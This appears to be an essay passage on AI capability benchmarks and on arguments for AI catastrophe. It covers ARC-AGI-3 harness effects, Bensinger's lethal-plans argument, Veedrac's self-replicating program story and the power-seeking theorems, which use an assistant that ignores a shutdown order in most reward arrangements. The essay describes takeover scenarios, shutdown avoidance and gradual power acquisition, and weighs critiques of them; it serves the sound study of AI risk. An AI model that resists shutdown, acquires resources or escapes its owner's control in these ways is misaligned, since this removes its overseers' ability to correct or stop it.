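The designers avoided letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go", so that outside knowledge would help as little as possible. The first level of each game is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the earlier ones taught. Ten people tried each game, and the designers considered only games that at least two of them completed.

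Scores depend on efficiency as well as success. If a typical successful human player needs $h$ actions to complete a level and the AI needs $a$, the AI's score for that level is

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2,$$

with a cap on the credit for beating the human figure. An AI that needs twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many would get 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15. So a score of 60% does not mean that the system solved 60% of the games. It could have solved nearly all of them rather wastefully.

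An agent would score 6.7% if it completed only the tutorial of every five-level game and matched the human player's efficiency. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% by the foundation's revised figures. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the standard conditions. With a different harness it scored up to 99.9%, and at its maximum reasoning setting it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could solve the games.

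These results count against the view that language models only recombine stored methods. Astra kept notes in a shorthand it made up as it played, recording where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make in what order. Those notes are guidelines for a new environment, which is what the heuristics generator is supposed to produce.

Ruthenis could answer that "write down the rules and search for a route" is a method the model learned in training. This is hard to refute, but it makes the distinction less important. If recombining old methods is enough to outplay most people at games neither has seen, it may be enough for many other unfamiliar situations.

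The results don't support the all-or-nothing claim either, although they don't refute it. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that in July 2026, between the two dates, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% under the standard conditions and Claude Opus 5 took the lead with a far higher score. That looks like steep growth with intermediate stages, and the squared formula makes it look steeper, since a system that halves its number of actions quadruples its score. Within a single game, though, progress looked more like a sudden jump. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understood how a game worked, it generally played about as efficiently as a person. Many such jumps at different times could produce a fairly smooth overall curve, so the curve does little to settle the argument.

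It is also unclear how much the models had practised on similar tasks. The foundation believes that high scores on its two earlier benchmarks partly reflected practice, because developers' training data came to include many puzzles like theirs. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, for example, used the correct code for the puzzles' colours in its reasoning, although the prompt never mentioned it. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation keeps most of the games private and deliberately made them unlike the public ones. This guards against memorised solutions, but a developer could still train a model on thousands of invented games in the same general style.

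### How much the harness contributes

The same model scored 62.7% and 99.9% on the same set of games, using two different harnesses. The standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The other, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's features for managing long conversations. It preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses the conversation when it grows too long.

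OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why keeping earlier reasoning matters. Under the official conditions, GPT-5.6 Sol lost its private reasoning after every action. It could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game afresh each turn. The oldest moves also disappeared as the record grew. When OpenAI's staff kept the reasoning and replaced the deletions with summaries, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

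| Model | Games | What the model could keep | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | Recent moves and brief notes | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | Its reasoning, with summaries | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | Notes it chose to carry forward | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | Its reasoning, with summaries | 99.9% |

The Decoder reported that ARC Prize at first defended using a single set-up for every model as the fairest comparison, but since September it has published both kinds of score. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only the second score came from the standard harness. The article also notes that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none". That is 34 points above its best score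 on the standard harness.

OpenAI's adapter supplied memory, and the model worked out the rules. The adapter contains no strategies for particular games, and it helped across almost the whole test. Some other harnesses do contain people's solutions. The foundation tested Claude Opus 4.6 with one that researchers had built around a few of the public games. In one game the harness raised the model's score from 0.0% to 97.1%, and in another the score stayed at 0.0%. The researchers' strategies evidently fitted the first game but not the second.

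The ability depends on both training and set-up. Training gives the model the skill to form and test ideas about a new situation, but on a long task that skill helps little if the model loses each idea before it can build on it. This matters for assessing danger because a test of a model in one set-up may be a poor guide to what it can do in another. A tester who used the official harness on GPT-5.6 Sol would have recorded about a third of the score the model could reach with two settings already standard in OpenAI's own products. ARC Prize can read the notes that a model keeps in the standard harness, but it cannot see the reasoning that the adapter preserves.

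Perception, like memory, may be a bottleneck. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (November 2026) argues that perception, rather than planning, determines results on ARC-AGI-3. It reports a score of 16.53 in the official competition, which limits systems to nine hours on one graphics processor with no internet access. The foundation had argued that perception did not hold the leading models back, since Claude Opus 4.6 could win a game from the same input once it had the right strategy. Both may be right about their own systems, because a small program may fail at the first of the six steps, making out what is on the grid, while a large model fails later.

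### Questions without a score

Every ARC-AGI-3 game has fixed rules and a definite way to win, and ARC Prize itself says this does not represent the complexity of the real world. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of language models, finds the result impressive but expects many problems with open-ended tasks. He calls the robustness of Astra's world models the key question.

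Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, is still uneven on ordinary office work. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures for a test that uses real spreadsheets and reports. The model answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts, so it got more than a third of them wrong at least once.

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on far more open problems, the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when data in tables no longer resembles what a model learned from. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model usage, additional computing power for experiments and full internet access. The researchers who had written the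 original papers then graded what the agent wrote.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in only for things like a bug in the harness, a deadline extension and a request for clearer writing. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors. But the papers were poor. On a scale from 1 to 6, one author gave a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

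The six steps help locate the failure. Both authors thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and much like their own early ideas, so the agents could generate candidates, but they scored those candidates badly. They dropped promising ideas, the most ambitious first, after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

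The agents were no better at revising their work. The one working on the data question rejected six approaches in its first fourteen hours and never changed direction again, although it had 110 hours left. AI reviewers kept finding serious faults in the drafts, including many that the human experts later raised, and the agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

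In the games, by contrast, the screen changes after every action, and completing a level confirms that the player was on the right track. In research, a failed experiment may mean that the idea is wrong or that the experiment was too small, and the agent gets no outside signal to distinguish the two. Ruthenis could take this as support, since the agents did well where established methods existed and badly where they needed a new one. Someone who thinks abilities grow gradually could equally say that judging a research idea is a harder skill, which the agents were not yet good enough at.

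Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew they were reading an AI's work. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. Another run on the data question, using GPT-5.6 Sol and a different harness, had similar results, so the choice of model and harness probably doesn't explain the failures. But both models came before Astra, and the experiment doesn't establish whether Astra's ability in the games would carry over to research.

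Even taken at face value, the rejections are only partly reassuring. An agent that cannot tell a good research idea from a bad one is unlikely to devise a sophisticated plan, harmful or otherwise. But an agent that can repair its own machines and run hundreds of experiments unaided could do a lot with a plan someone else had worked out.

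## The argument that the danger lies in the plan

In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, Bensinger says the danger of a strong AI lies in the nature of plans, by which he means action sequences that push the world into a state that is hard enough to reach. He calls it a common misconception that the danger comes from something murky about agents or self-awareness. He counts thoughts and written answers as actions, so his argument also covers an AI that only gives advice. His argument is the strongest case for danger without misaligned goals, because its main steps include no claim about what the AI wants.

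Bensinger's example of a hard task is inventing fast whole-brain emulation, which means copying a human brain into a computer that runs it at high speed. He supposes that someone draws a plan at random from all the plans that could be written down and would produce this invention, with the odds weighted by length. (As with Legg and Hutter's environments, there are infinitely many plans, so they cannot all have the same chance.) The person knows only that the plan would work. Bensinger thinks that pressing a button to carry it out would very probably kill everyone.

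### From a hard task to a lethal plan

Bensinger argues that inventing fast brain emulation takes so much new knowledge and technology that anyone who manages it will also be able to do many other dangerous things.

He then argues that a plan for such a task is more likely to work if it includes steps to gather as many resources as possible and eliminate potential threats. This is instrumental convergence applied to plans, whereas Bostrom applied it to agents with goals. A research programme with twice as many computers is more likely to finish, whoever runs it and for whatever reason. (Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that no leading defence of the thesis makes it strong enough to show that AI would disempower humanity.)

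The next premise is that human bodies are resources, as are the food, water, air and sunlight that keep people alive. People are also potential threats to almost any plan, because they could build a rival AI that carries out a different one. So a plan that takes everything useful and removes every threat will kill them, even if nobody involved is hostile to them.

Bensinger concludes from these premises that the vast majority of plans that achieve a very ambitious aim are lethal, though he accepts that some are not. One reader objected that a hunter-gatherer who heard about modern airlines might also have assumed that nobody could do anything so ambitious without enslaving and killing people on a huge scale. According to a reply beneath Bensinger's post, people could indeed build brain emulations in many ways that turn out well. But the people who built the airlines had human values, so their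 success is little evidence about plans from other sources.

Bensinger needs two more premises to connect random plans to real AI. He thinks current methods are on course to produce systems whose plans are more like random ones than like those of a civilisation of human geniuses, though he admits in a footnote that neither comparison is a good approximation. He argues that people trust plans because the ones they have seen were either weak or produced by human brains. He also thinks complicated machinery in those brains accounts for the difference. Developers would have to reproduce that machinery in detail, or invent something else that finds plans powerful enough for the task but much less dangerous than most.

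### A toy calculation

Narrowing all candidate plans to the ones that work is a matter of conditional probability. A small calculation, using only made-up numbers, shows what this step depends on.

Suppose a system comes up with 100,000 candidate plans for a task. Of these, 1,000 (1%) involve seizing resources in a way that does serious harm, and half of those would succeed. The other 99,000 are contained, meaning they don't involve this, and 10% of them would succeed. In total, 500 harmful plans and 9,900 contained plans would succeed, so about 5% of the plans that work are harmful.

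To illustrate Bensinger's argument, now suppose the task is much harder to do in a contained way, so that only 0.1% of contained plans succeed. There are still 500 harmful successes but only 99 contained ones, so about 83% of the plans that work are harmful, even though the system proposes the same mix of plans as before.

Finally, if the task stays hard but only one candidate in 100,000 is harmful, there is on average one harmful success for every 200 contained ones, and the figure falls to about 0.5%.

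| Harmful share of candidates | Success rate of contained plans | Harmful successes | Contained successes | Harmful share of successes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 10% | 500 | 9,900 | 5% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 500 | 99 | 83% |
| 0.001% | 0.1% | 0.5 | 100 | 0.5% |

In general, if $h$ is the harmful share of the candidates, and $s_h$ and $s_c$ are the success rates of harmful and contained plans, then

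$$\frac{\text{harmful successes}}{\text{contained successes}} = \frac{h}{1-h} \times \frac{s_h}{s_c}.$$

The first factor depends on which plans the system tends to propose, and the second depends mostly on the task. Difficulty raises the second factor only if it lowers the chance of success proportionally more for contained plans than for harmful ones. A task that made both kinds ten times less likely to succeed would not change the ratio.

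The formula also shows how strong a claim "vast majority" is. If 1% of candidate plans are harmful and half of those succeed, then 99% of successful plans will be harmful only if about one in 20,000 contained plans succeeds.

### Whether a harmful plan would work

The 50% success rate for harmful plans is plausible only if the AI has a fair chance against anyone who resists. One reader of Bensinger's post doubts this, comparing a new AI on its developer's servers to a naked human dropped among wolves, who would not do very well despite being far cleverer. Another points out that a superintelligent planner would prefer plans that are feasible and use few resources. If it didn't expect to overpower humanity, or expected the attempt to use too many resources, it would get what it needed some other way. In the second row of the table, cutting the success rate of harmful plans to 0.1% would reduce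 their share of successes from 83% to 1%, the same as their share of the candidates.

A reply to the post suggests how an AI might gain the power it needs. Companies would give it power to stay competitive, some people would help it out of curiosity or malice, and it could persuade lonely or desperate people to act for it. The reader who brought up wolves thinks such a gradual takeover would be slow enough to stop. That is reasonable if the AI has just been built, but less so if companies have spent years putting it in charge of things.

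### How hard the task has to be

Bensinger's conclusion covers only tasks that are hard enough, and it leaves open how hard that is. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* (Raemon, 2022) discusses an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, and the task of curing cancer. A speaker in its dialogue says the problem lies in the "raw difficulty of the search" for a plan, and that people wrongly place it in the AI that decides and acts.

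In a comment on Raemon's post, Ngo replaced "cure cancer" with other tasks, including beating a grandmaster at chess, writing a poem as good as Shakespeare's, solving the Riemann hypothesis (a famous problem in mathematics), founding a billion-dollar company and taking over the galaxy. The rest of the argument stays the same, yet it clearly fails for chess, which computers have mastered without hurting anyone. Ngo thought it very likely failed for the poem and guessed that it failed for the Riemann hypothesis too. He was willing to concede that it held for taking over the galaxy, but he asked what makes curing cancer so hard that training an AI to do it would produce a misaligned agent, when training one to play chess does not.

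One answer was that the danger depends on how difficult a task is and how closely it is tied to the rest of the world. Proving the Riemann hypothesis and starting a huge company are both difficult, but only the company involves dealing with everyone else. Ngo thought this made sense but asked why the threshold should be there rather than at tasks half or ten times as tricky. The person who proposed this answer admitted that nobody knows the exact threshold.

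Ngo and Yudkowsky had argued about similar cases in 2021. Yudkowsky allowed that a system might prove the ABC conjecture, another hard mathematical problem, by learning many shallow patterns, and that this might be safe. He didn't think this approach would work for AI safety research. In his view, an intellectual problem becomes dangerous when solving it requires a powerful mind to think about subjects in which harmful strategies are easy to find.

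Even chess looks less safe if the planner can think about more than the board. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out beneath Raemon's post that chess programs are safe because their programmers restrict what they can search. A person who had to win would buy Stockfish, a very strong chess program, instead of studying chess. Martin Randall, another commenter, imagined an oracle whose plan for beating a grandmaster begins with asking him how his trip to Madrid went. The grandmaster realises from this that his opponent knows about his affair, so he tries to lose gracefully.

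Generality matters to this argument because a more general system can consider more plans, including more contained ones but also harmful ones that a specialist could never have thought of. AlphaGo, for example, was limited to board positions and could not have considered blackmail. Ngo replied that playing chess very well doesn't require such a general system, so training for chess need not produce one. He hopes that the first AIs able to do groundbreaking science will be much worse at taking over the world than at science.

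Ngo and Bensinger also disagree about agents. Ngo told Bensinger it was "blatantly false" to call worrying about goal-seeking agents a misconception. Nate Soares, in a comment on Raemon's post, gives a reason to think their views are closer than they sound. The world is too large and chaotic for anyone to write out a full plan. A medical researcher's next experiment depends on the result of the last one. If each experiment has two possible outcomes, a complete plan for ten in a row has 1,024 branches, and a plan for thirty has over a billion. A workable plan therefore has to include something that looks at each result and decides what to do next. If so, most plans for the hardest tasks would contain an agent, whether or not an agent wrote them.

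### Where the candidates come from

The harmful share of the candidates depends on how developers build the system. Quintin Pope thinks Bensinger has this badly wrong. His reply to an earlier version of the argument appears beneath *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*. Developers train neural networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in whatever direction reduces the network's errors. Pope says this is nothing like picking at random from all the weight settings that would perform well. He adds that human plans don't look random either, even though evolution, which is also a search process, produced the brains that make them. So a search for a good planner need not produce one that plans at random.

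A defender of Bensinger answered that training is still a random draw, only biased towards some settings, and that Pope would have to show that this bias makes disaster less likely. Pope replied that any process can be described this way, and that the argument needs to specify which bias it assumes and how that bias differs from the one in human learning. He is right, because calling the candidates random doesn't determine whether 1% of them are harmful or one in 100,000, and in the toy calculation that changes the result from 83% to 0.5%.

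Pope added that people's brains differ too, sometimes drastically, yet patients whose brain hemispheres have been surgically disconnected don't have alien values. He also thinks that networks trained on human data pick up some human habits of learning. One of Bensinger's defenders accepted both points but suggested dropping randomness from the argument. In this version of the argument, people's plans have special features that come from human biology and culture. Large neural networks lack these, so their plans will differ from any person's far more than two people's plans differ from each other. The defender thinks the burden of proof lies with anyone who expects things to turn out fine.

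Bensinger had already argued that learning from human data is not enough, because a system can model people well without resembling them, just as it can model clouds without resembling a cloud. One reader replied that the system's inner nature may not matter. Its users could ask it how a person would do the task and follow that plan, and the plans people would use are very different from the full set of plans that work. This is a good reply for tasks that people could manage themselves, but it is less helpful for the tasks Bensinger has in mind, which may require plans that no person would come up with.

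Some evidence from current systems supports Pope's view. The research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested began with hypotheses much like the human researchers' own. But the test covered only tasks people had already done, and training that rewards success by any method could weaken the resemblance.

### How the AI chooses

Another commenter doubts that lethal plans would dominate even if the AI picked at random from the plans that work, favouring short ones. A plan that takes over the world and then builds a brain emulation might well be longer than one that just builds the emulation. If each extra bit halves a plan's weight, as in Legg and Hutter's formula, 20 extra bits reduce it to about a millionth. A takeover plan leaves less to chance, so more variations on it would also work, but that doesn't necessarily make up for its length. But a dangerous plan can be short if it starts something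 else that works out the details.

The same commenter suspects that the real trouble comes from assuming that the AI will maximise its chance of success, since it might instead take the first plan that seems good enough. This assumption makes a large difference in the toy example. In the first row of the table, only 5% of successful plans were harmful. Now suppose a system generates 100 candidates from the same mix and chooses the one most likely to succeed. It will choose a harmful plan whenever the candidates include one, which happens 63% of the time with 100 candidates and 99% of the time with 500. (This assumes that all contained plans are equally promising. If some were much more than 50% likely to succeed, the system would choose one of those.) So a maximiser can become more dangerous just by searching longer, even if the mix of plans it generates stays the same. Someone replying beneath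 Bensinger's post claims that any sufficiently powerful optimisation behaves like maximising in practice. If true, this greatly strengthens Bensinger's case, but the person gives no argument for it.

Turner, in *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*, argues that every version of the convergence claim depends on assumptions about how the AI chooses. By "psychology" he means anything that affects how the system computes its next action. He distinguishes instrumental convergence, which is a claim about most goals, from Bensinger's claim about most successful plans, which he calls "success-conditioned convergence". A claim about most plans needs a way of weighting them, and any weighting is an assumption about which plans the AI will think of and select. For example, an AI averse to lying will settle on a different plan from one that hates people.

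Turner agrees that the world determines how much less likely an AI is to succeed if it rules out dangerous plans. He calls this drop the alignment tax. In the first row of the table, the tax is 40 percentage points, because a system that would otherwise pick a harmful plan must accept a 10% chance of success instead of 50%. If there is no safe way to do something, as with torturing everyone forever, the danger is in the task. If safe plans are easy to find, the danger comes entirely from the AI. In between, it depends on whether the AI will accept the lower chance of success. Turner doesn't claim that it will, and he allows that training a system hard for success may, by default, produce one that selects dangerous plans.

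A commenter on Turner's essay thinks this is true but misses the point. The commenter compares the situation to two equal containers of gas joined by an open sliding door. Someone who closes the door will almost certainly fail to trap more than 55% of the particles on one side, because very few arrangements of the particles are that uneven. In principle, a device could track the particles and open the door only for those moving in one direction, but the number of arrangements still explains why an ordinary person will fail. In the same way, the number of lethal plans might explain why an AI that built brain emulations would kill people, even though someone could in principle design one that wouldn't.

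The commenter leaves open whether AI is really like the gas. One obvious difference is that developers select the systems whose behaviour they like, while nobody selects the gas particles as the door closes. The argument therefore depends on how well this selection works on tasks far beyond any that developers can test. It does show that an AI with no harmful goal can choose a harmful plan if it has no reason to reject it.

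### A program that calls itself

In *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, Veedrac (2022) tells a story about someone who owns a language model that is superb at predicting text. The model has no wants and no memory, and it cannot think coherently for longer than the equivalent of about ten human seconds. The owner asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests two online shops. When the owner asks for a better way, the model's plan is a program a few lines long. The program prompts the model for a list of ideas, prompts it to write code for each one, and runs all the code.

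The owner reads the program and doesn't run it, but Veedrac imagines what might have happened otherwise. The program might have crashed, or placed a lot of orders and done little else. But one of the copies of the model that it calls might infer that the copies ought to coordinate, and suggest keeping track of the time left. To do that, another copy has to rewrite the program that called it. The new version calls further copies, which suggest more improvements, and soon the programs are running on every machine in the owner's cluster. One branch starts storing its results in a database, becomes far better organised than the others and shuts them down. By this point the programs are ruthlessly pursuing paperclips, although the model they call is no smarter than before and still has no goals of its own.

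In Veedrac's view, the model wrote the program because training had made it good at finding answers that work, and a self-improving agent is a very good way to get a lot of paperclips. Forbidding the model to call itself would not help much, since it could recommend calling a different model. Asking only for advice on building a factory would not help much either if the best factory uses self-replicating machines that could also kill everyone. Veedrac compares this to the study of DNA, which people pursued for reasons other than ending the human race but which still brought biological weapons within reach.

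One commenter on the essay objects that it treats agency and optimisation power as independent, which the commenter calls clearly false under any reasonable definitions. The story gives this objection some support, because nothing bad happens until the program can act, see the results and adjust. Veedrac answers that agency puts power to use but doesn't supply it. A dog is an agent, and that alone doesn't make it dangerous. Both points can be true, since a system's strength may come from optimisation while the harm still requires an agent, human or artificial, to carry out what the system found.

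Another critic argues that most highly optimised outputs are harmless. Measuring a piece of wood to the nearest atom might require dangerous technology, but the result is just a number on paper. Someone replied that this example is safe because the domain is narrow, and a number can contain little else. The shortest *program* that gets the wood measured could be dangerous, because a program can act on the world. A dumpling optimised to weigh exactly one kilogram would do no harm, but a baseball optimised far enough for speed would end the world. One commenter's explanation is that human life depends on many conditions, such as the amount of oxygen in the air, staying within narrow limits, and that optimising hard for anything else pushes some quantity to an extreme. Another commenter added that this will often push other quantities to extremes too.

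The point about narrow domains is a partial concession, because it makes the danger depend on how much of the world the output can affect and how far the optimisation goes, much as Ngo's chess example does. The owner in the story also never said how many paperclips would be enough, so part of the problem is a misspecified objective.

Developers now routinely build agents that run their own code in a loop, though in 2022 it was fair to wonder who would allow this. Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents six days to work largely on their own, and nothing like Veedrac's swarm resulted. But those agents judged their own ideas poorly, whereas the model in the story has better intuition than any human who has ever lived. The owner in the story stayed safe by reading the program before deciding whether to run it, and a harness that runs code automatically omits that step.

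## What the power-seeking theorems prove

Bensinger relies on intuition when he says that most plans for very hard tasks would involve gathering resources and removing threats. Other researchers have tried to prove something similar about agents, and for years their theorems were a large part of the case for worrying. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, found no public examples of AI systems seeking power because of misaligned goals, but still thought that conceptual arguments and formal proofs justified expecting it from some future systems. One of the six researchers she interviewed guessed that such arguments deserved about 60% of the weight and real examples 40%.

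The best-known theorems come from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, which NeurIPS published in 2021. (Turner also wrote the essay on AI psychology from the previous section.)

### States, rewards and power

The theorems are about a Markov decision process, a simple model of an agent moving through a world with a finite number of states. In each state the agent picks an action, which determines the next state or the probability of each possible next state. A reward function gives every state a number, which the agent collects whenever it is in that state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy gets the agent as much reward as possible over time. The discount rate $\gamma$ (gamma), between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, so an agent with a rate near 1 is very patient.

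Turner and his co-authors define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They treat each reward function as a goal, work out how much reward an optimal agent could collect from a given state under each one, and take the average:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\left[V^{*}_{R}(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

- $s$ is the state whose power they are measuring.
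- $R$ is a reward function, and $\mathbb{E}_R$ is the average over all the reward functions under consideration, weighted by their probabilities.
- $V^{*}_{R}(s,\gamma)$ is the total discounted reward that an optimal agent can expect from $s$ onwards.
- $R(s)$ is the reward for being in $s$ now. The formula subtracts it because the agent cannot change where it already is.
- The fraction in front stops the result from growing without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

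Suppose the reward for each state is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever will get 1/2 on average, so that state has a power of 1/2. If the agent can settle in the better of two states, it can expect 2/3, and with the best of three it can expect 3/4. Power in this sense depends on the options an agent has, and an agent can gain it without taking anything from anyone.

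### A case with four end states

Suppose the charity organiser tells her assistant to shut down before it has bought the water. It can comply, or it can carry on and get the water from a wholesaler, the shops or a tanker company. Each of these four options leads to a different end state, which the assistant never leaves. Suppose also that the assistant is so patient that only the reward for the end state matters.

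The rewards 10, 6, 3 and 1 can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways, and the best policy is always to head for the state with reward 10.

| Where the reward of 10 falls | Number of arrangements | Best policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shutdown | 6 | Comply |
| Water from the wholesaler | 6 | Carry on |
| Water from the shops | 6 | Carry on |
| Water from the tanker | 6 | Carry on |

In 18 of the 24 arrangements, or three quarters, the assistant does best by ignoring the instruction. Any four different numbers would give the same result. None of the reward functions is defined in terms of survival or control. The assistant avoids shutdown because three of the four outcomes that could have the top reward can be reached only by ignoring the instruction.

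The proof works by swapping rewards. In any arrangement that gives shutdown the 10, swapping that reward with the wholesaler's makes carrying on the best choice. Different arrangements stay different after the swap, so at least as many arrangements favour carrying on as favour shutdown. When Turner and his co-authors write about "most" reward functions, they mean a count of this kind, in which they start from any reward function, rearrange which states get which rewards, and count the arrangements that favour each option.

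"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" uses the video game Pac-Man as an example. If the player goes left, a ghost kills him, while the other directions lead to thousands of possible outcomes. Staying alive is therefore optimal for most reward functions, even though most of them look nothing like the game's normal scoring.

Turner and colleagues proved only that the side with more options wins at least half the time, and asked whether having many possible swaps would guarantee a stronger tendency. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) showed that it does. In the assistant's case, three swaps work and never produce the same arrangement twice, so at least three times as many arrangements favour carrying on.

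### What the result depends on

The calculation assumes that the assistant behaves optimally and gives weight to later rewards. If it cared only about the next state, it would compare the reward for being off with the reward for still being on a moment later, and neither option would have an advantage. The model also assumes that the assistant can see the whole state of its world, which is rarely true of real tasks. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this and add that trained systems are rarely optimal. They state explicitly that their results do not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

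The most questionable assumption is the symmetrical treatment of rewards, which gives an arrangement with the 10 on shutdown the same weight as one with the 10 on the tanker. Developers don't assign rewards at random. An organiser who wants her assistant to stop when told will try to make stopping the best option. Stopping is the best option in a quarter of the arrangements, but the theorem doesn't show how hard it is to end up with one of them. Turner and colleagues recognise that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though they think it may still be difficult to find one without bad incentives.

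Even with all these assumptions, the best policy doesn't always seek power. In one example, one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. The action that leads to more power is best only a third of the time, because it is a detour for most reward functions.

### Agents that fall short of optimal

Turner and Tadepalli replace optimality with a much weaker condition called retargetability. A way of making decisions is retargetable if, whenever its settings lead it to choose the smaller set of outcomes, rearranging those settings can make it choose the larger set instead. An agent that always chooses the highest reward meets this condition, and so does a rule that reads a number from 1 to 6 and chooses death only if the number is 1. A rule that chooses death regardless of its settings does not.

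An agent that ignores its rewards and picks an end state at random also counts as retargetable. In the assistant's case, such an agent would carry on three times in four, so it would "tend to seek power" without having any purpose. The weak condition makes the theorem very general, but it also means that "tend to seek power" implies much less here than in ordinary speech.

The result also depends on whether an agent chooses among actions or outcomes. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player starts with five possible actions. Suppose he will die unless he climbs down the ladder. If the agent values actions in themselves, most of its settings will lead it to choose one of the other four and die. If it values outcomes, most of its settings will lead it to survive, because surviving makes many more outcomes possible. So the argument for self-preservation applies only to agents that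 choose actions for their outcomes.

The same game shows why more capable training might make the tendency stronger. DQN, an influential program from 2015, could not find its way out of the first room, so rewards in other rooms made no difference to what it learned. An algorithm that can explore several rooms, with a key in the first and a sword further on, will learn to stay if the key is worth more and to leave if the sword is. Swapping the two rewards changes its behaviour, so the algorithm is retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli expect better algorithms to be more retargetable in general. They infer that sufficiently advanced training will tend to produce agents that seek power over the world.

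That inference assumes that training gives agents goals that depend on the reward, which Turner and Tadepalli call speculation. Turner later criticised his own blog post about the theorems, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*. In a note added in May 2023, he said the post was correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment", and that it gave a very unrealistic picture of what rewards do. Rewards determine how a network's weights change during training, which may leave the network with goals unlike the reward function. A theorem about agents that maximise their reward may therefore not apply to it. He thought his work with Tadepalli treated rewards more realistically.

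*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) describes an attempt by Krakovna and Kramar to deal with trained agents directly. They assume that training gives an agent a goal that fits its behaviour in training, without specifying which goal, and argue that the agent would probably avoid shutdown in a new situation. This is also a mathematical argument, not an experiment.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

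Thorstad says that people often treat instrumental convergence as one thesis when they need three separate claims:

1. Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
2. A wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue power.
3. They are likely to pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

None of these implies the next. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. He does pursue some money, such as his monthly pay, but he does not want to rule the world.

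The theorems strongly support the first claim within their model, where having more options usually means being able to get more reward. They support the second only for agents that fit the model's assumptions, including the symmetrical treatment of rewards. They don't extend to the third. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that very patient optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. They also say they don't yet formally understand when, or whether, agents that seek power in their sense tend to disempower others.

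Thorstad thinks that resistance to shutdown doesn't support the third claim. It explains why people might fail to stop an AI that was already trying to disempower them, but not why the AI would try. An agent might resist shutdown without seeking to disempower anyone, for example so that it can finish saving the whales.

He also has a thought experiment about shutdown. Suppose developers replace the off state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless internal states that the agent can never leave, where it might count sheep. In the assistant's case, suppose Dreamland contains nine end states, each with a different flock. Adding the three ways of getting water makes twelve end states. If each has a different reward, the highest reward falls in Dreamland in nine of every twelve arrangements, so three quarters of the reward functions now favour entering Dreamland.

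If this would work on a real AI, the danger is easy to fix. If it wouldn't, the likely reason is that the AI sees no important difference between one flock and another. In that case, counting states is a poor way to predict what the AI will do, and the original count is also in doubt. Thorstad is sympathetic to this second answer. The same objection applies to anyone who uses a count to show that AI is safe. Applying the theorems requires some reason to treat two outcomes as different, and that reason depends on what the agent cares about.

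His last objection is that we learn little about an agent by rearranging its values. He imagines meeting an old lady who wants to cross the street. He values helping her at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. These values can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways, and in 18 of them a crime has the highest value. But he didn't need luck to end up with one of the other six, and inventing more crimes would not make him more likely to commit one. Similarly, an AI that learned its values from reasonably good training might not need luck to end up with good ones.

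This is a strong objection to treating the three quarters as a probability. It doesn't show that an AI's values will turn out well, because that depends on how reliably training instils values, and the model doesn't include training. Thorstad makes the same point when he says it is hard to assess in the model whether an agent could easily have had other values.

### Gallow on random desires

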